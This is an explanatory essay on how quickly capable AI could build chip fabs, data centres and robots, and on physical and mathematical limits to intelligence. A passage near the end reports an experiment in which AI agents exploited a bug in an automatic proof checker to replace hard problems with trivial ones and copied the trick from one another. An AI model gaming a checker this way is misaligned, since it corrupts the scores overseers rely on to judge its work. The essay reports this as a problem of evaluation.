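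A large fab holds about 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections to power, water, gases and other supplies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML and other toolmakers have long backlogs of orders, and 3DTested's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* questions whether TSMC could get its machines in time if it built much faster.

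### Data centres and their power

Data centres are quicker to build. Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days "from start to finish", according to a post by Musk quoted in Fortune (2024). It saved time by using an empty Electrolux factory. Other companies took about 15 months to build large clusters, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

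Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images to track the construction of xAI's next site. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment by October and 946 megawatts by June 2026, less than 16 months after the start. That is extremely fast but behind xAI's projection of a gigawatt of total power within 12 months, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports. Across the sites Epoch AI tracks, reaching a gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction.

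Supplying power to a data centre can take longer than building it. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years, including permits and grid-connection studies, and a transmission line at about a decade. The waiting list for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. An Ohio utility had to stop connecting new data centres partly because it couldn't add power as fast as companies could build them.

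xAI avoided much of this wait by installing its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Its method works only for someone who already has turbines or can buy a place near the front of the queue.

### Robots in production

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Output of humanoids has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, doubles about every eight years.

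Factory capacity is a poor guide to output. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* describes Agility Robotics' Oregon factory, which can build more than 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière put its production at 150 to 500.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into a humanoid robot, the supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Reducer makers can increase production, but they need time to expand their factories.

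### A chip factory ordered in January 2030

Suppose that in January 2030 a very capable AI system has a finished chip design, plenty of money and people willing to work for it, and wants to build a new fab with its own power supply. The table gives a low and a high estimate of how long each step would take. The estimates are based on the records above where possible, but the times for machine deliveries, installation and trial production are assumptions.

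| Step | Short | Long | What could shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site, building design and permits | 3 months | 18 months | Better planning; nothing for the wait while officials decide |
| Building and clean rooms | 12 months | 24 months | More labour and money |
| Delivery of lithography and other machines | 15 months | 36 months | Money, to buy a place in the queue |
| Power plant and transformers | 12 months | 60 months | Money |
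| Installing and connecting the machines | 5 months | 12 months | Better planning and more labour |
| Trial production | 4 months | 6 months | Better planning, but nothing below about three months |
| Raising output to its full level | 12 months | 24 months | Better planning |

Trial production takes at least about three months because a wafer, the silicon disc that chips are made from, takes that long to pass through an advanced factory.

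The total time is less than the sum of the steps, because the AI system can order the machines and the power plant on the first day, while people are still preparing the site. The finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it.

In the short case, the building is ready after 15 months, just as the machines arrive. Workers finish installing them in month 20, and the first usable chips come out after 24 months, in January 2032. The fab reaches full output in January 2033.

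In the long case, construction ends in month 42 and the machines are in place by month 54, but power doesn't arrive until month 60. The first usable chips come out in July 2035, and the plant reaches full output in July 2037. The whole process takes three years in the short case and seven and a half in the long one.

The short case is achievable with good management. It allows 21 months from the start of construction to production, about the average for Taiwan in the 2010s. The long case allows 42 months for construction, installation and trials, about as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab took, plus six months of waiting for power.

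A superhuman planner might beat Taiwan's average, but speeding up one step may not shorten the whole project. If workers finished the building in six months instead of twelve, the short case would still take three years, because the machines wouldn't arrive until month 15. The AI system could outbid another customer for those machines, but that customer's fab would then open late. To increase the total supply, it would have to help ASML and its suppliers expand, and their factories have critical paths too.

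The power supply may be easier to speed up than the long case suggests. VerWey reports that an advanced fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, which averages about 60 megawatts. Colossus 2 had several times that within eight months. But a fab needs very steady power. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, several chip factories shut down for weeks, which cost Samsung alone more than $270 million.

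An AI system that only needed more chips in 2030 would do better to start with existing fabs. TSMC is already converting machines from an older process to make more of its newer chips, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. New fabs will also open in 2030 if companies start building them in 2027 or 2028, before any such AI system exists.

### The industrial explosion

The example assumes that people build at roughly their present speed. In an industrial explosion, machines would build more machines, and production would accelerate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides this process into three stages. An industrial explosion would start later than an intelligence explosion, because physical work is harder to automate, and it would be slower at first.

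In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each one in real time and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better guidance could make workers about twice as productive and better organisation could make firms three times as productive. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could also double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would give roughly ten times today's physical output.

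The tenfold figure is probably too high. The best firms often have better workers and equipment, so the first two gains overlap. Making ten times as many products would also take far more materials and energy, unless factories wasted much less.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the factories can then reproduce themselves. A network of machines makes the parts for more machines, including the trucks, power stations and mining equipment that the network needs, so no single robot has to build a copy of itself.

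Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to direct it. The first is based on how fast factories could pay for more factories. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment it used. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make the stock two to four times as productive, which would bring the doubling time down to a year or less.

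This calculation leaves out some of the capital that would have to double. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which need mines, power stations and railways. If those take longer to pay for themselves than factories do, the whole system will double more slowly than manufacturing alone.

The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night (three times the hours) and matches the best workers (twice the output) would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If a robot costs about $100,000, it would pay for another in five months. But that price assumes that existing factories spread their building costs over many years. If robots had to build new factories for every doubling, the time would rise to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human planners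 and engineers would reduce it to about one year.

Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but both include a large guess about how much AI would improve productivity. In an appendix, Davidson and Hadshar also describe the likely initial doubling time as "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### How fast it could become

If robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, each doubling takes less time than the last. Using experience curves, which show how costs fall as production rises, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. For the economy as a whole, the figure is about three doublings.

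This is hyperbolic growth. If the growth rate doubles after every m doublings of the stock, the growth exponent p is 1 + 1/m. With m = 3, p is 1.33 and each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.8 years. As in any such model, a minimum doubling time removes the singularity.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that minimum. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the doubling time for robots could eventually fall to days or weeks.

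They also extend the experience curves over a billionfold increase in robots and get a median doubling time of a few hours. The curves aren't reliable over so large a range. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the installed capacity of solar panels, an often-cited example of falling costs, has grown about 100,000-fold since 1976. A billionfold increase is 10,000 times larger.

### From a million robots to a billion

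The doubling time strongly affects when robots would transform the economy. A million robots become slightly more than a billion after ten doublings. The table shows how long that takes if there are a million capable robots in January 2030 and the doubling time stays constant.

| Doubling time | Time to a billion robots | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 60 years | 2090 |
| 2 years | 20 years | 2050 |
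| 1 year | 10 years | 2040 |
| 6 months | 5 years | 2035 |
| 1 month | 10 months | November 2030 |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | March 2030 |

The starting number of robots matters much less than the doubling time. If the number doubled every year, starting with ten million robots instead of one million would bring the billionth robot in 2036 rather than 2040. Starting with one million and halving the doubling time to six months would save more time.

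The dates move earlier if the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves over every three doublings, the world reaches a billion robots after about 4.4 years, in the middle of 2034.

### The case for rapid growth

Factories have expanded very quickly in wartime. Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after sudden jumps in demand. The table converts their yearly growth rates into doubling times.

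| Product | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 37 months | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 30 months | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | No growth | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 80 months | 30 months |
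| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | No growth | 16 months |

None of these products doubled faster than about every five months. That makes a doubling time of six months to a year believable for a product that governments and companies desperately want. The wartime record doesn't support doubling every month, although AI-run factories might grow faster than human-run ones did.

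Much of the wartime growth came from converting car factories, and conversion is still faster than building from nothing. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. Tesla is converting car production lines in Fremont to make humanoid robots, according to Gasgoo's *Musk's Next Card*. China can build a new factory almost as quickly. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière allow two years or more for a new factory in most Western countries.

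Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives the most optimistic estimate for converting car factories to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, of around 1.5 tonnes each. If factories could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. Without car factories, doubling production every year from 10,000 robots would take 17 years to reach the same output, though he guesses that superintelligent AI could make this two to ten times as fast.

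A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* makes a rougher comparison with wartime aircraft production, which he thinks grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then only doubled each year. Converting existing factories could produce this pattern, because a country eventually runs out of factories to convert.

Living things show that machines made of ordinary atoms can copy themselves in hours, but that speed depends heavily on what their surroundings supply. Bacteria double quickly in a warm broth full of nutrients, and rats eat food that plants have already made. A robot factory starting with ore has much more to do. Biology also doesn't provide a design for a machine that can both copy itself that quickly and build other things, such as trucks.

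The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that people could build such machines by guiding molecules into place. In principle, molecular manufacturing could produce almost any stable structure, from computer chips to medical devices, and copy its own equipment. This would be the third stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. Small machines can work faster partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in materials more quickly.

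The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a mechanical hand made of atoms would be too thick to place single atoms and would stick to the ones it held. Defenders of the idea reply that cells already build proteins with molecular machines, which don't need such hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that biologists could start with the cell's machinery and gradually engineer it into less natural forms.

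Smalley's objection therefore doesn't rule out every kind of molecular manufacturing, but nobody has built a general-purpose system. Doubling times apply only once a first machine can copy itself. Before then, researchers have to run experiments, and there is no trend for estimating how long those will take.

### What would slow it down

A Nautilus article argues that making more of an advanced product requires making more of everything that goes into it. Robots need factories, the factories need materials, and somebody has to mine and move the materials. The article concludes that a robot revolution will take "decades at best".

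Denain and Rivière answer part of this argument with their figures. The world already makes 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, far more than a million humanoids would need. Only a few components are scarce, but they can limit how many robots get built, and they are the main weakness in Todd's estimate. Half the weight of a car is no help if most of it is sheet steel, because robots also need parts such as planetary reducers, which are used in load-bearing joints. A simple humanoid contains about six of these, so a billion humanoids would need six billion, about 2,000 times what the world makes now.

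Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots becomes enormous at the end of 2027. Taking factories and components together, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production then doubled every year, the total would pass a billion between about 2037 and 2040. Their figures assume that ordinary people run the expansion without help from robots, so capable AI could bring the dates forward.

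Mines take longer to open than factories, but a long delay doesn't determine the growth rate. Suppose a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year. The robots will have enough ore if they always start enough mines for a population eight times as large as the present one. Building that far ahead takes a larger share of their labour, and for the first three years they depend on mines that people have already opened or begun.

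Turbine queues, grid connections and transmission lines also limit energy growth in the early years, long before the supply of sunlight does. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that humanity produces only about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun.

Regulation could delay growth for longer, because officials can refuse permission altogether. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* describes the local, state and federal reviews that American fabs have to pass before construction begins. However, a strict country slows its own industry more than the world's. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that authoritarian governments might grow faster because they are more willing to ignore environmental rules. Other countries would then face pressure to relax their own rules.

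Manufacturers also have to learn by producing. During the Second World War, the American government spent vast sums on synthetic rubber, yet building the industry from almost nothing took four years. TSMC's managers needed a slow first project in Arizona before they could speed up the second. AI could shorten the learning by studying every machine at once and immediately applying what it learned at one factory to all the others, but the first factory would still have to run long enough for its faults to appear.

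### What "not immediately" can mean

A capable AI system could change the physical world in as little as a few months where the necessary equipment already exists. A company can fill an empty building with chips in four months or convert a car plant in less than a year, and AI could start directing human workers even sooner. This assumes that suppliers have the parts in stock and officials don't object.

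Anything that needs new factories is more likely to take years. A chip factory ordered in January 2030 would produce its first chips between 2032 and 2035. Reaching a billion robots by 2040 would require a million capable robots in 2030 and doubling that number every year. Those robots would also have to do nearly all the work of making more robots, which today's robots cannot do.

The delay could last decades if robots remain too clumsy to replace most workers, if a few scarce parts limit production, or if governments keep people in charge of every important step. At the recent doubling rate, a million robots would not become a billion until 2090.

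A transformation within weeks would need machines that copy themselves about as fast as insects do. People would first have to invent those machines and make the first ones in laboratories and factories that still ran at the older, slower speeds.

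## The upper limits of intelligence and of what it can do

A superintelligent system with a thousand years ahead of it could wait for any number of permit reviews and chip factories, so construction times would matter less to it. Whether its capability would ever stop growing is a separate question.

People often confuse three claims: that intelligence has a ceiling, that capability has a ceiling even for a perfect reasoner, and that one of these ceilings is close to the human level. Well-tested physics and mathematical proof provide very strong support for a ceiling on capability. The third claim has much weaker support, but it matters far more for the next few decades.

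*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper argues that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

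### The best possible reasoner

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on *From AGI to ASI*, had earlier proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence. An agent's score is its average success at every task that a computer could simulate, with simple tasks counting for more:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V, summed over all such tasks

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the task, and V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in it. A task whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much. The score has a maximum because rewards have a maximum and the weights add up to a finite total.

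Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, reaches that maximum. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how its world works and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted that observation well. It then compares all possible plans by their average reward under the weighted hypotheses and takes the first step of the best one. It also experiments without being told to, because information that improves later choices raises its expected reward.

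Nobody can run AIXI, because a computer weighing every hypothesis would have to know which programs eventually stop and which run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this in every case. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would stop if the answer was "runs for ever" and run for ever if the answer was "stops", so the checker would be wrong either way.

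Real systems can approach AIXI, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. On this definition, intelligence has a ceiling that no real machine can reach.

The definition is open to criticism. It averages over all computable worlds, but we care about only one. The original theory also leaves AIXI outside the worlds it considers, because AIXI is uncomputable, so AIXI can't reason about a machine like itself, though a recent extension addresses this. And a score with a maximum can always be converted into one without a maximum, just as reliability can be converted into time between failures. AIXI is still useful as a test case because it shows what would remain impossible if intelligence were never the limiting factor.

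### Random codes, lost games and the weather

A safe with a random six-digit code has a million possible combinations. AIXI would need about 500,000 attempts on average to open it, and so would a child trying each code in turn. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong attempts, AIXI's chance of opening it is three in a million. A clever burglar might find a drill, persuade the owner to talk, or try the owner's birthday, which many people use instead of a random code. Those methods need tools, access or further information, and without them greater intelligence does not improve the odds.

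In some games, one player is bound to lose if the other plays correctly. Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three stones from a pile of twelve, and whoever takes the last stone wins. After each of the first player's turns, the second player can take enough stones to bring the total for that round to four, which leaves eight, then four, then none. However intelligent the first player is, he loses to anyone who knows this trick.

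Superior intelligence can make up for a bad position if the opponent makes mistakes, and how bad a position depends on the opponent. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters after starting the game a knight down, because a grandmaster makes enough small mistakes to lose the advantage. In real conflicts, a player may also be able to change the rules or refuse to play.

The weather limits prediction in another way. Forecasters never measure today's weather perfectly, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially:

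error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the time in which an error doubles. A forecast stops being useful once the error reaches a certain size. If the starting measurements become ten times as precise, the error needs another 3.3 doublings to reach that size. When d is a day and a half, each tenfold improvement therefore extends the forecast by five days. A millionfold improvement adds only a month, and an extra year would need measurements about 10^73 times as precise.

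Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested this with global weather models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days. Further improvements would probably add less, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Meteorologists often put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. A perfect reasoner with perfect equations would face the same limit if it had the same measurements.

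An agent can still prepare for events it can't predict, just as people build roofs without knowing which days it will rain.

### What computing costs in energy and time

AIXI gets its computing for free, but a real machine needs energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is

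1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

A gigawatt would therefore pay for at most 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second.

Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 arithmetic operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, or 10^21 a second from a gigawatt. This figure can't be compared directly with Landauer's limit, which applies to each bit erased, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, a plausible round number for ordinary logic circuits, a gigawatt at Landauer's minimum would power 3.5 × 10^26 operations a second, about 350,000 times as many as current chips perform.

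The energy efficiency of ordinary chips will probably level off much earlier. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. But Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, although nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

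Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated a more basic limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics restricts how often a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. The maximum rate is 2E/(πħ), where E is the system's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to energy, contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 10^31 bits. Its temperature would be close to a billion degrees, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion.

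The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and a processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 200 million cycles in that time. The parts of a system spread over the whole planet would have to work mostly on their own, because waiting for each other's answers would take so many cycles.

The speed of light also rules out permanent exponential growth in anything that needs matter or energy. In t years, a civilisation can expand at most t light-years in every direction, so the volume it can reach grows with the cube of t, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If that doubled every year, it would match the Sun's entire output after 44 years and the output of 100 billion Suns about 37 years later. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could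 have reached most of its stars by then. Hyperbolic growth is faster still, so it can't continue forever either.

### Problems that outgrow the computer

For some problems, even an enormous computer helps little. In 3-SAT, for example, there are n switches and a list of rules. Each rule involves three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 30 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work.

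The table shows the largest puzzle that each of three computers could be sure to solve in a year, on the generous assumption that one attempt takes one operation. The last column uses a cleverer method, whose running time grows roughly as 1.31^n.

| Computer | Operations in a year | Trying everything | Cleverer method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current chips, one gigawatt | 3 × 10^28 | 94 switches | About 240 switches |
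| One gigawatt at Landauer's minimum, 1,000 bits per operation | 10^34 | 113 switches | About 290 switches |
| Lloyd's kilogram | 2 × 10^58 | 193 switches | About 500 switches |

Lloyd's computer is more than 10^29 times as fast as the data centre, but it can only handle a puzzle about twice as large. The cleverer method on current chips does better than Lloyd's computer trying every possibility. In this case, intelligence helps more than any possible increase in hardware.

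For decades, computer scientists generally assumed that the hardest 3-SAT puzzles take exponentially growing time to solve, however clever the method. This assumption is called the exponential time hypothesis. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the new method takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time (a fixed power of the puzzle's size). It therefore doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

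Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof within hours. GeekWeek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models had found it on 16 October. Both companies used Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's checked version establishes a slightly weaker time limit than its paper, but still refutes the hypothesis. Independent experts had not finished examining either proof when the companies made their announcements.

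Even if the result holds up, it would have little immediate practical use, because the new method needs enormous computing power. But it would show that some supposed limits on intelligence are only assumptions. Ryan Williams, one of the researchers organising the independent review, had doubted the hypothesis for years, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

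A better method can also move a limit without removing it. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its Mythos model found a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack still takes exponential time, so defenders can restore the original security by doubling the key size, but larger keys remove much of what made HAWK attractive.

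These limits also concern the worst case and the exact answer. Chess has more than 10^44 possible positions. At 10^21 positions a second, a gigawatt data centre would need over 10^15 years to visit each one once. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligent system could not play provably perfect chess, but add that this may hardly matter. An ordinary phone using good approximations already plays better than the world champion. For many other problems, nobody can tell in advance how good an approximation could be, and the only way to find out may be to find one and run it.

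### Finite does not mean low

The limits mean that capability cannot be unbounded. They are much less useful for predicting what AI could do in 2035, because many are very far from being reached, though a few are close.

| Quantity | Today, roughly | Ceiling, roughly | Room for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second from a kilogram of computer | 10^15 | 5 × 10^50 (Lloyd) | 10^35-fold |
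| Humanity's power supply | 2 × 10^13 watts | 4 × 10^26 watts (the Sun) | 20 trillion-fold |
| Arithmetic operations per joule | 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^17 (Landauer, 1,000 bits per operation) | 350,000-fold |
| Length of a useful daily weather forecast | 10 days | 2 weeks | 1.4-fold |
| Efficiency of a steam power station at 600°C | 47% | 66% | 1.4-fold |
| Efficiency of a silicon solar cell | 28% | 29% | Less than 1.1-fold |

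A superintelligent engineer could do little to improve the efficiency of an ordinary silicon solar cell, but could make it much cheaper or switch to a cell made of several materials, which has a higher efficiency limit. So when one design is limited, there are often other ways to serve the same purpose better.

Ord makes a similar point about growth curves, which can level off many powers of ten above their starting point. Before growth levels off, a system can become extremely useful or dangerous. It could break into a hospital's computers without approaching Landauer's minimum, and no law of physics forbids a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Genewein and colleagues stress that we can't tell from their list of limits whether superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate.

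The human brain is also unlikely to be the best that physics allows. It runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt would power 50 million brains. Its fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 120 metres a second, about 2.5 million times slower than light. It evolved under constraints that don't apply to a data centre: it had to be made of living cells, run on the food our ancestors could find and fit through the birth canal.

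Digital systems have further advantages that grow with computing power. An engineer can copy a system with everything it has learned, pause it, move it to better hardware or run it faster. Copies of the same system can directly pool what they learn, while people have to explain things in words. This makes a ceiling exactly at our level unlikely on physical grounds, though it doesn't prove that machines will surpass us at everything.

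### The case for an early plateau

Returns to intelligence could still diminish long before reaching physical limits. Luuk supports this view with simulated researchers who pick the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise guess. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 made them only 2% to 12% faster. When they began with 70% of the relevant knowledge and faced no built-in dead ends, a superintelligent researcher (β = 0.9) finished just 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one (β = 0.1).

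Much of this ceiling comes from the model's assumptions. β is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the simulation supplies all the hypotheses in advance, whereas a better scientist may think of one that nobody had listed. The results also support an early plateau only if human scientists are already near the top of the β scale. In the simulated physical field, a researcher with β = 0.9 was 82 times as fast as one with β = 0.0009.

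Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that might slow or stop progress beyond human-level AI, with possible remedies for each. Three are familiar from earlier forecasts, namely scarce money and resources, harder research and deliberate slowdowns. The other four are a shortage of training data, the possible inadequacy of today's neural networks, an "abstraction barrier" and the difficulty of evaluating superhuman work.

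Developers may run out of high-quality human text to train models on this decade, and training a model naively on its own output can make it worse. But a system can search for better answers than it would normally give, then train on those. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way by playing against itself. Those games have exact rules for who wins, while most subjects have no equally exact way to check an answer.

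The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's colleagues. He suspects that today's models, which learn concepts such as force and cause from human writing, can't form new concepts of that kind from raw data. A modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, seems highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test of whether an AI system could discover general relativity from the information Einstein had. He said that no system at the time could pass.

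Recent AI mathematics offers evidence for both sides. Scientific American describes an AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more from them. That fits the idea that AI only recombines human concepts, but people had missed a proof that was within their reach. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects more supposedly hard problems to prove to have easy solutions, partly because a reputation for difficulty keeps people from trying. Even if the abstraction barrier is real, existing concepts evidently allow discoveries that people haven't made.

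Evaluation may be the more serious obstacle. To improve a system beyond human level, developers need a way to tell better answers from worse ones when no person can. Otherwise they may reward the wrong thing. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An improvement process that relied on the checker's scores would have rewarded the cheating.

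This gives some support to Ord's suspicion that AI could level off in work that computers can't check. Political judgement is an example, because good feedback on it is scarce and takes years to arrive.

Even if individual AI systems stopped becoming more capable, developers could still run large groups of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could do ten billion times as much AI work as now, or run more copies of each current system than there are people. As with experiments, extra copies would help little where each step depends on the last. Ten more years of such growth is a very strong assumption, but far less growth would be enough to run millions of human-level researchers.

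Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to stall before it matches people across the board, or to pass that level fairly smoothly, than to stop exactly there. To stop there, several of the frictions they describe would have to become hard barriers at about the same point.
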